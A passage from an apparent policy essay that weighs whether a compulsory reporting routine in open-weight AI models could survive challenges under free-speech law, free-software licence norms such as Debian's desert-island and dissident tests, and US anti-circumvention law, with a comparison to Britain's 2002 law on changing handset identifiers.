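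A reporting requirement might survive in court even if weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that decrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could defend a reporting requirement on the same ground.

Developers could also object that having to write the routine is compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016 against a court order to create software for unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone without Apple's help and dropped the case, so the judge never ruled on the argument. The digital-rights group EFF considers California's original age-signal law unconstitutional, mainly because it would block young people from lawful speech, which reporting a copy would not do.

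### What open licences will tolerate

Free software customs conflict with compulsory reports more directly than any statute does. Contributors to Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, use informal tests to decide whether a licence is free enough for software they include. In the "desert island" test, a castaway who cannot send messages must be able to change the software and share it with others on the island without breaking the licence. In the "dissident" test, someone living under a repressive government must be able to pass a modified program to friends without revealing to anyone else who they are or even that they have it.

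A licence that required every running copy to report would fail both Debian tests, because the castaway could not send the report and the dissident would be endangered by sending it. A gated model with an ordinary open licence would pass, provided that recipients could share copies freely, since only people who download from the developer's page would have to register. The tests apply to what a licence requires, so they allow voluntary counts. Debian runs an opt-in survey of installed programs called popularity-contest.

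Early versions of the Apple Public Source License, from 1999 onwards, imposed a milder form of compulsory notice by requiring people who deployed modified versions of the software to notify Apple. The Free Software Foundation refused to accept these as free licences, objecting to the central control and the loss of privacy. It accepted version 2.0, which Apple published in 2003 without the requirement.

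These norms aren't legally binding. A developer may write any terms it likes, and several popular models come with restrictions that Debian would reject. But a release with such restrictions doesn't count as open source, so the developer may lose some users and, in the EU, the lighter paperwork.

### Would the law punish someone who removed the routine?

A developer that included a reporting routine might hope that copyright law would protect it. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Denuvo relies on in its suit against voices38, forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools to do so. EU law has a similar rule for effective technical measures.

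A routine that sits beside ordinary weights does not control access to them. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker claimed Section 1201 protection for a check between its printers and their toner cartridges. A federal appeals court disagreed, because anyone who had bought the printer could read the program that the check was said to protect from the printer's memory. Open weights are similar, since anyone can read the file without running the routine. A permissive licence weakens the claim further, because Section 1201 applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority, and Apache 2.0 authorises recipients to modify what they receive.

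Encrypted weights with a key server would fit the statute better, because the file is unreadable without the owner's permission. The developer would still have to show that copyright covers the weights. In 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Engineers choose the model's design and training data, but an automatic process sets the weights, and it remains unsettled whether the engineers' choices are enough to make them the authors.

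Section 1201 also has an exception that seems to fit software that reports to its developer. People may disable a measure that collects personal information about their online activities if it gives no conspicuous notice and no way to prevent the collection. They may do this only to stop the collection, not to gain access to a work. A developer could avoid the exception by clearly telling users about the reports, even if users had no way to turn them off.

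Section 1202 might protect a mark in the weights, because it forbids removing information such as an author's name or licence terms in order to enable or conceal infringement. It does not protect personal information about users, so a mark that named the developer could qualify, but a code that identified an individual licensee might not.

A legislature could avoid these difficulties by making it an offence to remove the routine, whatever the copyright position. Britain did something similar for mobile phones in 2002, when it made it a crime to change the unique number that identifies a handset, with a maximum sentence of five years. Changing a phone's number is easier to detect than removing the routine from a model would be. A phone normally sends its number to the network whenever it connects, so an operator can notice a number that is blocked or appears in two places at once. If a model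 runs offline, the police would usually learn that someone had removed the routine only after finding the copy.
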